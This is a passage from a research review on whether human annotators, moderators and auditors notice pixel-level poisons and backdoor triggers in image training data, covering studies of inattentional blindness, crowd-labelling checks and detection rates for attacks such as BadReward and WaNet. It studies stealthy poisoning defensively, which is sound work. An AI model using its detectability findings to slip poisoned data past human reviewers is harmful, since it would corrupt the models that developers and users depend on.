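*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports a trial of greyscale and blurred images in a working review operation at Google. The trial compared reviewers' decision quality, time per item and mood before and after the change, with mood measured by a standard questionnaire on positive and negative feelings. Greyscale significantly changed the emotional impact and was easy to introduce. Reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to work with.

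Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, looked for a way to blur images that still let people moderate them. They had Mechanical Turk workers use six versions of an interface, some of which let workers remove the blur when needed. These interactive versions reduced the emotional impact on workers without making them slower or less accurate.

Neither study included images with altered pixels, and moderators look for different things than people who label training data. Both studies are still relevant to how much detail people need to judge an image's content. Workers who can moderate accurately from a partly blurred picture rely on shapes and overall composition, much like the people in Zhang and colleagues' test who could count objects after half a second.

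The same displays would remove most traces of faint noise. Greyscale discards all the colour speckle and, if the three colour values changed independently, reduces noise of 8 to brightness noise of 5.3. A standard (Gaussian) blur with a spread of five pixels removes far more, cutting independent noise of 8 to less than half a step. Workers using the interactive designs could still uncover the full picture, but they would have no need to if they could already tell what it showed through the blur.

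## What are reviewers asked to judge, and do they notice tampering unprompted?

Even when a review copy keeps the faint grain of a pixel-level poison, the reviewer has to notice it and think it worth reporting. Annotators have little reason to do either, because their task is to say what a picture shows. Two studies showed altered images to people who had not been given a description of the tampering, and in both very few people reported it.

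### What the instructions ask for

ImageNet's workers saw a set of candidate images with a category's definition and a link to its Wikipedia article. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues write in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that they asked workers to "verify whether each image contains objects of the synset". Each ImageNet category is one synset, a group of words with the same meaning, such as "car" and "automobile". To get a varied collection, they also encouraged workers to select images "regardless of occlusions, number of objects and clutter in the scene". A worker following this advice would accept an odd-looking picture of a dog as long as it contained a dog.

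COCO's workers had to name more things, but they were asked the same kind of question. The instructions in Han and colleagues' copy of the interface tell workers to "drag and drop icons from the bottom panel to matching objects in the image". Lin and colleagues report that workers at the outlining stage who did not want to trace an object could give two other answers, neither about the condition of the picture. They could say that the picture contained no object of that category, or that somebody had already outlined all of them.

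Writing questions and answers about images also depends on their content. For *VQA* (2015), an early and widely used visual question-answering dataset, Antol, Agrawal and colleagues asked workers to imagine a smart robot that could recognise objects and scenes, then write a question that would probably stump it but that any person could answer by looking at the picture. Workers doing this look for relationships, intentions and humour in the scene, and have no reason to examine the grain in the background.

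Preference tasks come closest to asking about image quality, but only when annotators compare images. A person choosing between two generated pictures may reject the noisier one, and could reject a poisoned image for that reason. In preference data for vision-language models, both answers are about the same picture, so noise in it gives the annotator no reason to prefer either.

### Where workers click and what they miss

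In the ImageNet replication, Han and colleagues also checked workers' clicks on the selected pictures for which ImageNet already had a box around the object, and found that 82.9% fell inside a box.

Much of that figure comes from the object usually being large and near the middle in ImageNet pictures, so it doesn't prove that people attend to the object and ignore the rest. Han and colleagues calculated that always clicking the exact centre would score 83.9%, slightly better than the workers did, and that random clicks would score 48.2%.

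Two more informative measurements show that workers were finding the object and moving to it, at least in many cases. In 16.1% of the pictures, the centre lies outside every box, so a centre click would always fail. Workers still hit the object in 56.5% of those. Mouse records also show that the cursor was on the object only 39.3% of the time when it entered a picture, but 82.9% of the time when the worker clicked.

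The clicks also depended on what the employer asked for. In a pilot, Han and colleagues changed the cursor to a red circle and told workers to "click on the object of interest". The share of clicks on the object rose from 70.7% to 91.7%, and the time per page did not change meaningfully. Workers can evidently adjust what they do when instructed, which is one reason to doubt that they would report something the instructions don't mention.

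Clicks do not record where workers looked, so the click data are better evidence of what workers were trying to find than of what was in view. A pixel-level poison usually alters the object as well as the background, and a worker who looks only at the object is still looking at altered pixels.

Workers also overlook the content they are looking for. In the COCO replication, single workers marked 61.9% of the categories present. Lin and colleagues had seen the same problem in the original project, where even experts working alone missed things that were plainly in the picture, and the combined answers of several crowd workers covered more categories than those of any single expert.

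The ImageNet task was simpler, since workers had to look for only one category at a time. Yet when Han and colleagues showed workers the 1,281,167 training photographs that the original project had accepted, the workers selected only 71.8% of them in the first round. A second round with the remaining photographs raised the total to 86.7%. Some of the other 13.3% were borderline cases or already had wrong labels, so not all of them were oversights.

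These rates are not a strict limit on how often people notice tampering, because someone who overlooks a chair might still notice a very grainy picture.

### Why a clean-label poison passes quality control

Quality control on a labelled dataset mostly compares one person's label with another's. For ImageNet, several workers judged each image independently, and an image entered the dataset only if it won a convincing majority of their votes.

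The number of votes depended on the category. At least ten workers voted on an initial sample of images from each category. The researchers used these votes to work out how likely an image was to belong in the category after a given pattern of yeses and noes, then collected votes on every remaining image until that likelihood passed a threshold. Russakovsky and colleagues mention that an image of a Burmese cat might need five voters, and images of cats in general far fewer.

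An altered photograph of a cat would pass quickly because most workers would see a cat and vote yes, outvoting anyone who objected to grainy fur.

Employers also test workers by mixing in images for which they already know the right answer. Russakovsky and colleagues did this with the people who checked bounding boxes. Han and colleagues compared workers' COCO labels with the existing ones, and refused payment if a worker found fewer than a third of the known categories or put fewer than three quarters of the icons on the right object. They rejected 365 tasks, or 8.8%, on these and similar grounds. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that commercial platforms keep a trust score for each worker based on such tests.

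As with the pay rules for ImageNet, workers lose nothing by missing a poisoned image, and suspicious workers may even score worse. If a platform scores people by how well they agree with known or majority labels, rejecting a picture of a dog because its texture looks wrong counts as an error. Unless the tool has a separate button for reporting strange images, the worker does best to label the picture a dog.

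Checks by a second person have the same gap. In COCO, three to five workers judged whether each outline matched its object well. Lin and colleagues discarded the bad outlines and had somebody else trace those objects again, but they kept the photographs in the dataset. Before outlining, workers also had to pass a training task that tested how accurately they could trace an object, and only about one in three succeeded.

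Accuracy figures for finished datasets measure whether the labels are correct, so they can't rule out tampering. An independent group checked images from 80 ImageNet categories at each level of the mammal and vehicle branches and found that 99.7% had the right label. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 images from the competition's test set by hand and found five errors, which is also 99.7% accuracy. The result could have been the same if all 1,500 images had been clean-label poisons, because those are altered images whose labels still look correct.

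### What people see in a glance

Research on vision helps explain why workers can answer questions about a picture's content quickly and accurately and still miss other things in it. In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996), Thorpe, Fize and Marlot flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked people to respond if they saw an animal. People were right about 94% of the time, even though they had never seen the photographs before. Their brain activity differed between pictures with and without an animal from about 150 milliseconds after the flash.

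Seeing an image for a fiftieth of a second is thus often enough to answer the kind of question ImageNet's reviewers were given. Processing takes longer than the flash because the brain continues after the image disappears, and deciding and pressing a button add more time.

Looking longer and more carefully does not solve the problem if the viewer is looking for something else. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for failing to see a visible thing because attention is on another task. Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested it on experts in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. Radiologists scroll through a CT scan as a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body. In the last case, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the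 average nodule.

Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla, despite years of practice at finding small abnormalities in this kind of image. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at its location.

Other research has tested people who do know what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools among other objects, in a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

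When targets are rare, people give up on each image sooner and more readily answer that there is nothing there, understandably, because at a prevalence of 1% someone who always answers "nothing" is right 99% of the time. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff disputed that this explains the extra misses. When they let people correct their last answer, the extra misses largely disappeared, which suggested that many were hasty keypresses rather than failures to see the target.

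Haste is a less convincing explanation for the cancers radiologists missed in a hospital study. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the daily workload. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

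### How far the laboratory results carry over

The gorilla result is relevant to ordinary annotation, where workers are busy with one question and don't expect tampering, but it doesn't imply that 83% of annotators would miss a poison. Recognising a dog is easier than searching a chest scan, so a worker labelling dogs may have more attention to spare. The gorilla, though, was a large, recognisable shape in one place, while noise within a budget of 8/255 is faint, has no shape, and looks much like the effect of a bad camera or heavy compression. Even someone who notices the noise would need a reason to suspect an attacker.

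The rare-target results apply to a different situation, an audit in which people are searching for tampering, but here too the percentages can't simply be carried over. Volunteers looking for a hammer know what one looks like, while an auditor may never have seen a poisoned image. Auditors also aren't told which poisons they missed, so they can't learn from their mistakes. Poisons may also make up far less than 1% of a web-scale dataset, and 1% was the lowest prevalence that Wolfe and colleagues tested. Rarity probably still affects auditors in a similar way, so one who has opened several hundred clean images in a row is likely to look less carefully at the next.

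### Students diagnosing a failing model

The most direct evidence on unprompted detection comes from *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (Kelly, Flanery and Chamon, 2024), which surveyed people at a university who had some background in computing. The altered images change their subject when software shrinks them, here from a dog to a cat or the reverse, unlike the usual pixel-level poisons. The changes are strong but limited to scattered pixels, and they can leave visible dots.

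The researchers recruited through departmental mailing lists and in classes, and 78 of 129 responses met their criteria. Participants reported an average of 3.29 years of experience in computer science and 0.38 years in industry. More than 90% had some college education but no degree yet, although the education percentages fit 127 people, so they seem to describe nearly all respondents rather than the 78 who met the criteria.

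Participants read that a model for telling cats from dogs was performing badly. They saw the model's design and some of its training images, and ranked four possible explanations: the images, the training settings, the choice of model, or no problem at all. They then explained their choice. Nobody told them that the images might be altered, though every image they saw had been. Kelly and colleagues had exaggerated the alterations, pairing contrasting pictures so that the dots would stand out.

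Most participants correctly suspected the training images, which had the best average rank, 1.78, ahead of the training settings at 2.11 and the model at 2.36. But their explanations rarely involved an attack. Two of the 78 participants (2.6%) wrote that someone had tampered with the images, and five others mentioned noise. Others blamed sampling bias or wrote that the dogs had too many cat features.

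That last remark may be more accurate than it sounds, because traces of the hidden cat could have shown through if a participant's browser shrank the pictures to fit the screen. Participants may equally have guessed that a cat was hidden there from the story of a model that confuses cats and dogs. The survey cannot show which happened.

The researchers then revealed the attack, explained how it worked and described the dots. When asked whether they had considered an attack earlier, 38 participants (48.72%) said they had, though only two had mentioned one in their written explanations. Some of the other 36 may have thought of an attack but judged it too unlikely to mention. But participants answered after learning about the attack, when it is easy to believe one had suspected it all along. The written explanations are therefore a better guide to what these people would have told a developer.

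Finally, participants tried to pick out the altered images from a set of three altered and four clean ones. On average, 57.29% of participants marked each altered image and 37.11% marked each clean one. Kelly and colleagues describe the first figure as the share of people who identified the three altered images, but it is an average over the three, so the share who found all three cannot be higher.

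A typical participant marked 1.7 of the three altered images and 1.5 of the four clean ones. About 54% of the images they marked were altered, compared with 43% expected from marking at random. The explanation therefore helped only a little, even though the alterations had recognisable signs that participants had just read about. People who were new to the attack marked more of both the altered and the clean images than the 17 who already knew of it, so they may simply have become more suspicious of every image.

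The survey has several weaknesses as a measure of what reviewers would do:

- Participants saw no clean images in the first part, so there is no false-alarm rate to set beside the two who named tampering. Some people might have blamed tampering whatever they saw.
- Two people out of 78 is a small count. Allowing for chance alone, the true share could be anything from 0.3% to 9%.
- The participants were volunteers, mostly students, and the researchers excluded 51 responses. An experienced engineer might do better.
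- An anonymous online survey gives no control over screen size, zoom or how long people looked.
- The story of a failing model already told participants that something was wrong. An annotator in routine work gets no such hint, and would probably be less suspicious.

The participants also did better than they would have against a careful attack, because the alterations were exaggerated. Kelly and colleagues expect better-matched pairs of pictures to be harder to spot, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

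### A blind test with altered preference pairs

Duan and colleagues present BadReward, an attack on text-to-image models that poisons preference data, in which people choose the better of two pictures for the same prompt. The attack depends on annotators choosing the altered picture of their own accord, so the researchers had to test whether they would. The test used the usual pixel-level poisons, with a budget of 8/255.

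Three annotators independently judged 120 pairs of pictures in each of two conditions, 20 for each of six attack goals. The researchers intended one picture in each pair to be worse. In the first condition, the other picture had hidden pixel changes. In the second, it had no hidden changes but openly showed what the attacker wanted the model to produce, such as eyeglasses on an old person.

Annotators preferred the altered picture in 91.67% of pairs, compared with 70.83% for the picture that openly showed the attacker's aim. The hidden changes evidently did not spoil the picture enough for annotators to usually prefer the alternative. This is only weak evidence that nobody noticed the changes, because annotators can still prefer a slightly grainy picture to a bad one.

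The annotators also had to flag anomalous images, a task Duan and colleagues call an audit. They flagged 0.83% of the altered images overall, or one in 120, and none in the second condition.

The overall figure is lower than what individual annotators reported. Individually, the three flagged between 0.83% and 7.50% of the altered pictures, or between one and nine of the 120, so their average could not be as low as 0.83%. The overall preference rate of 91.67% can't be an average either, since the highest individual rate was 89.17%. A majority vote would explain both figures.

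If the result was a majority vote, at least two people flagged one altered picture, and only one person flagged each of several others. The ranges imply that the three annotators together raised between 11 and 19 flags in 360 judgments (3.1% to 5.3%). Between nine and 18 of the 120 pictures (7.5% to 15%) would have drawn at least one flag. A developer who followed up every flag would have looked at many more of the altered pictures than one who waited for two people to agree.

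Those reports may have been unrelated to the hidden changes. In the second condition, where the pictures had no hidden changes, individual annotators flagged up to 5% of them, and flags made up 1.7% to 3.3% of all judgments. The comparison is imperfect because these pictures contained the attacker's chosen content, but the rates are close enough that much of the flagging in both conditions could be a reaction to ordinary flaws. All the pictures were AI-generated, and such pictures often have flaws.

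The annotators were not entirely unprompted, because the audit question was about anomalies. Duan and colleagues write that they told the annotators about the task orally and warned them that some images might show disturbing content, such as blood. They mention no explanation of pixel changes and no examples of altered pictures, and leave the full protocol to the supplementary material. After a warning about blood, an annotator might well have taken "anomalous" to mean disturbing or nonsensical content rather than faint noise.

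Duan and colleagues call the study small and its evidence limited. They also designed the attack and claim that it is stealthy, so they had an interest in finding a low detection rate. One flagged picture out of 120 is compatible with a true majority-vote rate of up to about 4.6%, and with only three annotators, the study gives little information about how much people differ.

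## Can people spot altered images when they are told to look for them?

Annotators working on another question almost never report tampering. People who know that some images may be altered find many more of the altered ones, often in a few seconds per image. But their detection rates in published studies range from 4% to 99%, depending on the kind of alteration, the size of the picture and how readily participants call an image suspicious.

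### Twenty published attacks, judged by computing students

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested attack designers' claims that their alterations are imperceptible. They rebuilt 20 published attacks, in 23 versions, and applied them to six image collections. Senior and graduate computing students at three institutions then returned 1,526 questionnaires containing 30,369 judgments.

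Half of the attacks in the test were backdoors. The other half were evasion attacks, which alter an image to fool a trained model and leave the training data unchanged. Most of the evasion attacks spread faint changes over the whole image, as pixel-level poisons do. Liu and colleagues set the perturbation budget to 8/255 for the evasion attacks that needed one.

Each questionnaire had 20 items and came in one of three versions:

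- With the original alongside, participants saw pairs of images and said whether the two looked identical. In one pair in ten, they were.
- With clean samples, participants saw three unaltered images from the same collection, then judged 20 others as benign or suspicious.
- With no reference, participants judged 20 images without seeing any samples.

Reviewers can compare an image with its original only if they have the original. Someone reviewing images from the web has, at best, some trusted images of a similar kind.

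Participants did best when they saw the original alongside, flagging 75.9% of altered images and 5.2% of unaltered ones. With clean samples, they flagged 62.2% of altered images and 12.5% of unaltered ones. With no reference, they flagged 67.9% and 23.7%.

Participants took a median of 91 seconds to review 20 pairs, or about 4.6 seconds a pair, and 66 seconds to review 20 images with clean samples, or 3.3 seconds an image. The ImageNet workers in Han and colleagues' pilot took about 2.5 seconds an image to pick out categories such as French bulldogs. People who were looking for altered images therefore needed only a few seconds to catch more than half of them. This makes it less likely that annotators miss tampering only because they are in a hurry.

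However, the conditions were favourable. Every picture fitted into a square of 200 by 200 pixels, so participants could see it all at a glance. In the paired version, nine out of ten pairs contained an altered image. Tampering is unlikely to be that common in a real dataset, and in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments people missed more targets when targets were rare.

### Detection rates and false alarms

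Liu and colleagues expected participants with no reference to do worst, and were surprised that they caught more altered images than those who had seen clean samples. They concluded that people unfamiliar with a dataset are not easily fooled. But these participants also flagged nearly twice as many unaltered images, and Liu and colleagues describe them as more aggressive, so some of their extra detections came from being more suspicious of images in general.

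Psychologists separate suspicion from the ability to tell two kinds of image apart with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). They convert each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, written z, and subtract one from the other:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

People who cannot tell altered images from unaltered ones flag both equally often, so their d′ is 0 no matter how readily they flag images. A d′ of 1 corresponds, for example, to flagging 69% of altered images and 31% of unaltered ones, and a d′ of 2 to flagging 84% and 16%.

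Participants in Liu and colleagues' study who had seen three clean images detected a smaller share of the altered images than participants who had no reference, but they were better at telling altered images from clean ones. The study's rates give a d′, a measure of this ability, of about 1.5 with the clean images and 1.2 without. These values are rough because they pool many people and many kinds of image. In a batch where half the images were altered, about 83% of the images flagged by participants who had seen clean images would really be altered, compared with 74% for those who had not.

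*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced a backdoor whose trigger is a slight bending of the picture instead of added noise. Liu and colleagues' participants flagged 17.8% of these bent images with clean samples and 32.6% without. False alarms also nearly doubled without the clean samples, and d′ stayed between 0.2 and 0.3, so participants could barely see the bending in either condition.

The false-alarm rate also depended on what the collection's unaltered images looked like. Images in MNIST-M, which are handwritten digits on scraps of photographs, look odd even when nobody has altered them. Participants flagged 30.3% of the unaltered MNIST-M images when shown clean samples and 48.8% when not. For unaltered ImageNet photographs, the rate stayed below 5.5% in every condition. People already know what a photograph should look like, so reviewers of ordinary photographs may gain less from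 clean samples than reviewers of unusual material, such as medical scans.

### Faint noise, patches and tiny pictures

The averages combine alterations that differ greatly in visibility. Five of the 23 versions put a small patch on the picture, such as a black-and-white square. Participants flagged 92.7% of patched images when shown the original alongside and 89.0% when shown clean samples. Evasion attacks that spread faint noise over the whole image were harder to see, and participants flagged 62.0% and 49.4% of those images, respectively. The 49.4% rate corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1.

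Three backdoors also used whole-image noise, and participants flagged 70% to 80% of those images. Liu and colleagues explain that a backdoor has to teach the model a strong feature, which takes stronger noise. Their measurements support this for two of the three, whose images differed from the originals by about 11 steps out of 255 (root mean square), compared with six to eight for most of the evasion attacks with a budget of 8/255. One of these two, Hidden Trigger, is a clean-label attack, which makes it the study's closest match to a pixel-level poison with a fitting caption. The match is not very close, though, because Jian and Yang's poisoned preference images differed from their originals by only about five steps.

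Fainter noise was harder to find. One evasion attack looks for the smallest change that will work, which in this test was about two steps. Participants flagged only 23.3% of its images, even with the original shown alongside.

Some changes were much harder to spot without the original for comparison. When participants could see both pictures, they flagged 98.6% of the images the attacker had altered with an Instagram-style colour filter. Without the original, they flagged only 33% to 39%, because many harmless photographs also have filters.

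This also affects how far developers can trust the similarity scores in attack papers. Liu and colleagues ranked the attacks by 24 such scores and compared each ranking with the detection rates. For PSNR, one of the scores Jian and Yang report, the correlation was −0.82 when people saw the original alongside the altered image and −0.48 when they did not. A correlation of −1 would mean that greater similarity always went with lower detection. For whole-image noise alone, the correlation without the original was still −0.75. Similarity scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which of two noise attacks people will notice more, but a poor guide for filters, bends and patches.

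Enlarging the images probably raised the detection rates. Five of the six collections contain tiny images, many of them 32 pixels wide, which Liu and colleagues enlarged fourfold for display. Enlargement, like zooming, makes fine noise easier to see. They shrank the ImageNet photographs slightly, to 200 pixels, and participants found noise harder to spot in these, which the researchers attribute to the photographs' more complex content. Participants found most alterations suspicious on plain backgrounds, such as those in computer-generated digits, and the researchers expect the same for a blue sky or a white wall.

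The ImageNet results are the most relevant to a reviewer of web photographs. Liu and colleagues plot these rates without giving an average for noise, but the overall figure of 49.4% is probably too high for such a reviewer.

### Workers who were not looking

Liu and colleagues originally planned to use Mechanical Turk. They paid 50 cents for each of 200 questionnaires and accepted only workers whose employers had approved more than 95% of their earlier work. Each questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones to check that workers were paying attention.

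Workers labeled about half of the identical pairs as different, and about half of the completely different pairs as well, so their answers were close to random. The researchers abandoned the trial because of its cost and the poor data. They link the result to reports of fraudulent workers and bots on the platform.

Low pay is an unlikely explanation. At the students' median pace, 50 cents for 91 seconds comes to almost 20 dollars an hour, far more than the labelling studies paid. A developer who bought the same 200 questionnaires without the control pairs would have received verdicts on 4,000 pairs and might not have realised the verdicts were worthless.

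### Tests by the designers of altered images

Nguyen and Tran tested whether 40 people could spot their bent images, after training them in how each attack works and what traces it leaves. They mixed 25 pictures of traffic signs with an altered copy of each, and participants judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. The researchers repeated the test for four older attacks.

Participants flagged 61.4% of the bent signs as altered but only 17.4% of the genuine ones, a d′ of about 1.2. This is well above chance, though far below the 91% to 99% they achieved on altered images from the older attacks. Nguyen and Tran take the results as evidence that people cannot detect the attack, because participants missed 38.6% of the bent signs, which is not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But someone who was guessing would flag bent and genuine signs equally often.

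In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, 20 people tried to find one poisoned image among five. The researchers prepared 200 such groups from each of three datasets, and participants chose wrongly 80.78%, 80.43% and 79.45% of the time, about the 80% expected from guessing.

Participants had to pick exactly one image per group, so general suspicion could not raise their score, but carelessness could lower it. Somebody who clicks at random also scores 20%, and the test had no obviously altered images to show whether participants were paying attention. If each of them judged all 600 groups, they looked at 3,000 pictures, and some may well have begun to guess. The attack also differs from a pixel-level poison because it alters an AI image generator's internal representation while it makes the picture, so the change may be a small difference in content instead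 of added noise.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested noise closer to the usual kind in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, although theirs is an evasion attack on already trained vision-language models. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered images in random order and labelled each as perturbed or clean. At a budget of 8/255, they flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the unaltered ones. At 16/255, they flagged 42% of the altered images and 2% of the unaltered ones.

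Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered images went unflagged even at the larger budget, 16/255. A developer could be more hopeful, because almost every flag at that budget was correct. A typical participant flagged about ten altered images and at most one clean one at 16/255, and about seven altered images and two clean ones at 8/255.

In the same paper, ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed, when in fact all 40 were. Participants picked 84% of the images from an older attack, AnyAttack, and 32% of those from the researchers' own attack. These percentages can only rank the attacks, because everyone had to pick 20 images and the four rates would average 50% however visible the alterations were.

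The ranking is still informative, because the attacks had the same limit on pixel changes but differed greatly in visibility. The size of the changes alone does not explain the differences. SSA-CWA, a second older attack, changed pixel values by about 15 steps on average, slightly more than AnyAttack's 14, but participants picked only 54% of its images.

Two other tests show how much depends on the budget and on the kind of change:

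- People can add noise to their own photographs to stop others from training an image generator on them, and *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests such noise on pictures of faces. Volunteers identified the altered picture 88.3% of the time at a budget of 16/255 and 60.8% of the time at 8/255, and performed at chance at 4/255. The figures fit a choice between two pictures, where guessing scores 50%.
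- *IAP* (2025) tests a patch designed to be hard to see. Its 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and each saw 20 pairs of an altered image and a clean one. They could answer that the left image was altered, the right one, both or neither. They picked out the new patch in 4.2% of pairs and a rival's patch in 94.5%.

The 94.5% is a useful control because it shows that participants were paying attention when they missed the new patch. The test also shows that patches can be hard to notice, although Liu and colleagues' study found high detection rates for them.

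### A screened online panel

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six evasion attacks designed by other teams, none of which has a perturbation budget. Three change a photograph's colours, and three use image generators to redraw some or all of it, so they are not pixel-level changes in the usual sense.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and 346 people completed the task. Each rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They spent an average of about six to eight seconds on each image.

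People rated the altered images well below the real photographs for all six attacks. Average ratings ranged from −1.69 to −0.52 for altered images and from 0.59 to 1.03 for real photographs. Even for the most convincing attack, the altered images averaged 1.1 points below the real ones.

Fazlija and colleagues had decided to call an attack imperceptible only if the gap was demonstrably smaller than 0.2 points. They point out that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, because a small or careless study can miss a real one. Few of the attack designers' tests meet this standard. For example, the group that found chance performance on one image in five called the result "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing", which is weaker than showing that people have at most a small ability to spot the poisons.

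The six attacks may have been unusually visible. Fazlija and colleagues aimed them at a model trained to resist small changes, so the attacks probably had to alter the images more.

Some people missed even obvious alterations. Before the main task, people had to identify the altered picture in at least five of six pairs, where the alterations were plain noise, filters or odd colours. Nearly a quarter of those who reached this check (117 people) failed it. The 346 participants were therefore better or more attentive than the people who first signed up, and a developer who hires reviewers without such a check should expect worse results.

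Convincing alterations also made people doubt real photographs. The groups that saw the two most convincing attacks (judged by the gap between ratings of real and altered images) gave real photographs average ratings of 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.92 to 1.03 in the other groups. Those two groups also spent about two seconds longer on each image. Similarly, Nguyen and Tran's participants wrongly rejected 17.4% of genuine signs mixed with bent ones, but 2.6% to 13.1% of those mixed with older attacks. The false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on the attack, so a developer can't measure it on easy cases and assume it holds for other attacks.

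### Why the results disagree

The tests differed in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| Test and task | Images and display size | Warning | Clean reference | Expected from guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: identical or different? | Six collections, 200 × 200 pixels | Asked to find differences | Original alongside | Same rate on clean images | 75.9% flagged; 5.2% false alarms |
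| Liu and colleagues: benign or suspicious? | Same | Asked to find suspicious images | Three clean samples | Same rate on clean images | 62.2% flagged; 12.5% false alarms |
| Liu and colleagues: benign or suspicious? | Same | Same | None | Same rate on clean images | 67.9% flagged; 23.7% false alarms |
| Nguyen and Tran: genuine or not? | Traffic signs | Trained on each attack | Originals mixed into the same set | Same rate on clean images | 61.4% flagged; 17.4% false alarms |
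| *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*: pick one in five | Three datasets, from tiny pictures to photographs of cars | Briefed on typical traces | None | 20% correct | 19.8% correct |
| Zhao and colleagues: perturbed or clean? Budget 8/255 | 50 images, one at a time or together | Told to look | None | Same rate on clean images | 27.4% flagged; 6.9% false alarms |
| Zhao and colleagues: same task, budget 16/255 | Same | Same | None | Same rate on clean images | 42% flagged; 2% false alarms |
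| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack*: identify the altered picture, budget 8/255 | Faces | Asked to find it | Probably a second picture | Probably 50% correct | 60.8% correct |
| *IAP*: left, right, both or neither? | Pairs of images | Told to look | Clean image alongside | 25% correct | 4.2% correct |
| Fazlija and colleagues: rate from modified to real | ImageNet photographs | Shown examples of alterations | None | Equal ratings | Altered images 1.1 to 2.7 points lower |

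Accounting for false alarms removes some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' participants flagged 49.4% of images with evasion noise, mostly at 8/255, while Zhao and colleagues' flagged 27.4% at the same budget. But Zhao and colleagues' participants were also less willing to call any image altered. The d′ values are about 1.1 and 0.9, so the two groups were about equally good at telling the images apart.

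The tests also gave fairly similar results for the effect of the budget. Assuming the volunteers who looked at faces were choosing between two pictures, their d′ was about 0.4 at 8/255 and 1.7 at 16/255. Zhao and colleagues' figures give 0.9 and 1.9. At 16/255, people who are looking for altered photographs can usually tell them from clean ones, though those who are reluctant to call an image altered may still miss half of the altered ones. At 8/255, the budget that Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang both used for their poisons, people do better than guessing but miss many. At 4/255 they are probably guessing, although only one of these tests used a budget that low.

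Knowing what to look for may help more than a general warning. Liu and colleagues' students detected bent images with a d′ of 0.2 to 0.3, while Nguyen and Tran's trained participants reached 1.2. Training probably accounts for much of the difference. People who expect bending can check whether a round sign is actually round, and the two bent images that participants caught most often had a slightly flattened circle and a curved edge. But Nguyen and Tran's participants also had two advantages that Liu and colleagues' students lacked. They saw only traffic signs, which have familiar shapes, and their test included the original of every altered picture.

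Designers who test their own attacks have an interest in low detection rates, and they choose the images, the instructions and the competing attacks. In the tests reported by Nguyen and Tran, *IAP*, and Zhao and colleagues, the designers' own method was among the hardest to see. This may reflect favourable choices, but designers also try to improve on earlier attacks and publish when they succeed. Liu and colleagues, who had no stake in Nguyen and Tran's bending attack, also found it the hardest to see when participants did not have the original image. Nguyen and Tran's attack was less visible than its predecessors, as they claimed, but people could still detect it, which they had denied.

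The age of the attacks could explain part of the gap between the independent tests and the designers' own. The attacks Liu and colleagues tested all date from 2022 or earlier, and later designers have had time to hide their changes better. But newer attacks are not always harder to see. Of the six that Fazlija and colleagues tested, the oldest and simplest, which shifts a picture's colours, got higher ratings than four of the five more elaborate ones.

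None of these participants worked at the pace of paid annotators. Fazlija and colleagues recommend that future studies exclude anyone who averages 2.5 seconds or less per image, because they are probably not paying attention. Han and colleagues' ImageNet workers averaged 1.13 seconds in the main run. Under that rule, most of them would have been excluded as inattentive, even though they were doing the job they were paid for.

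## How much of a large image dataset does anyone look at?

Reviewers can only flag images they open, however good they are at spotting alterations. People looked at every image in ImageNet, and at most of the images several times. Nobody has done this for a dataset of billions of images. Instruction-tuning datasets are small enough for people to check completely, but for many of them a model wrote or scored the text and people looked at only some of the images.

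### ImageNet: votes on every picture

Russakovsky and colleagues report that by August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, all verified by hand. Software collected candidate images from search engines, and workers then voted on them. TinyImages, a collection of 80 million internet pictures, each 32 pixels wide, had no such check, and Russakovsky and colleagues say it contains many errors.

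Voting on every picture was feasible partly because the question was quick to answer. Slower tasks covered fewer images. In the 2012 version of the competition dataset, workers drew boxes around objects in 523,966 of the 1,281,167 training images, about 41%.

Later checks covered even less. Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 images by hand from a test set of 100,000, or 1.5%, and found five wrong labels. That is enough to estimate the error rate, which probably lies between 0.1% and 0.8%. But models do not train on the test set, so the recheck gave no information about any particular training image.

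### LAION-5B and CommonPool: software chose the images

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software searched the archive for images with alternative text, the description that a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. It downloaded the images and dropped any image-text pair with less than five kilobytes of image data or fewer than five characters of text.

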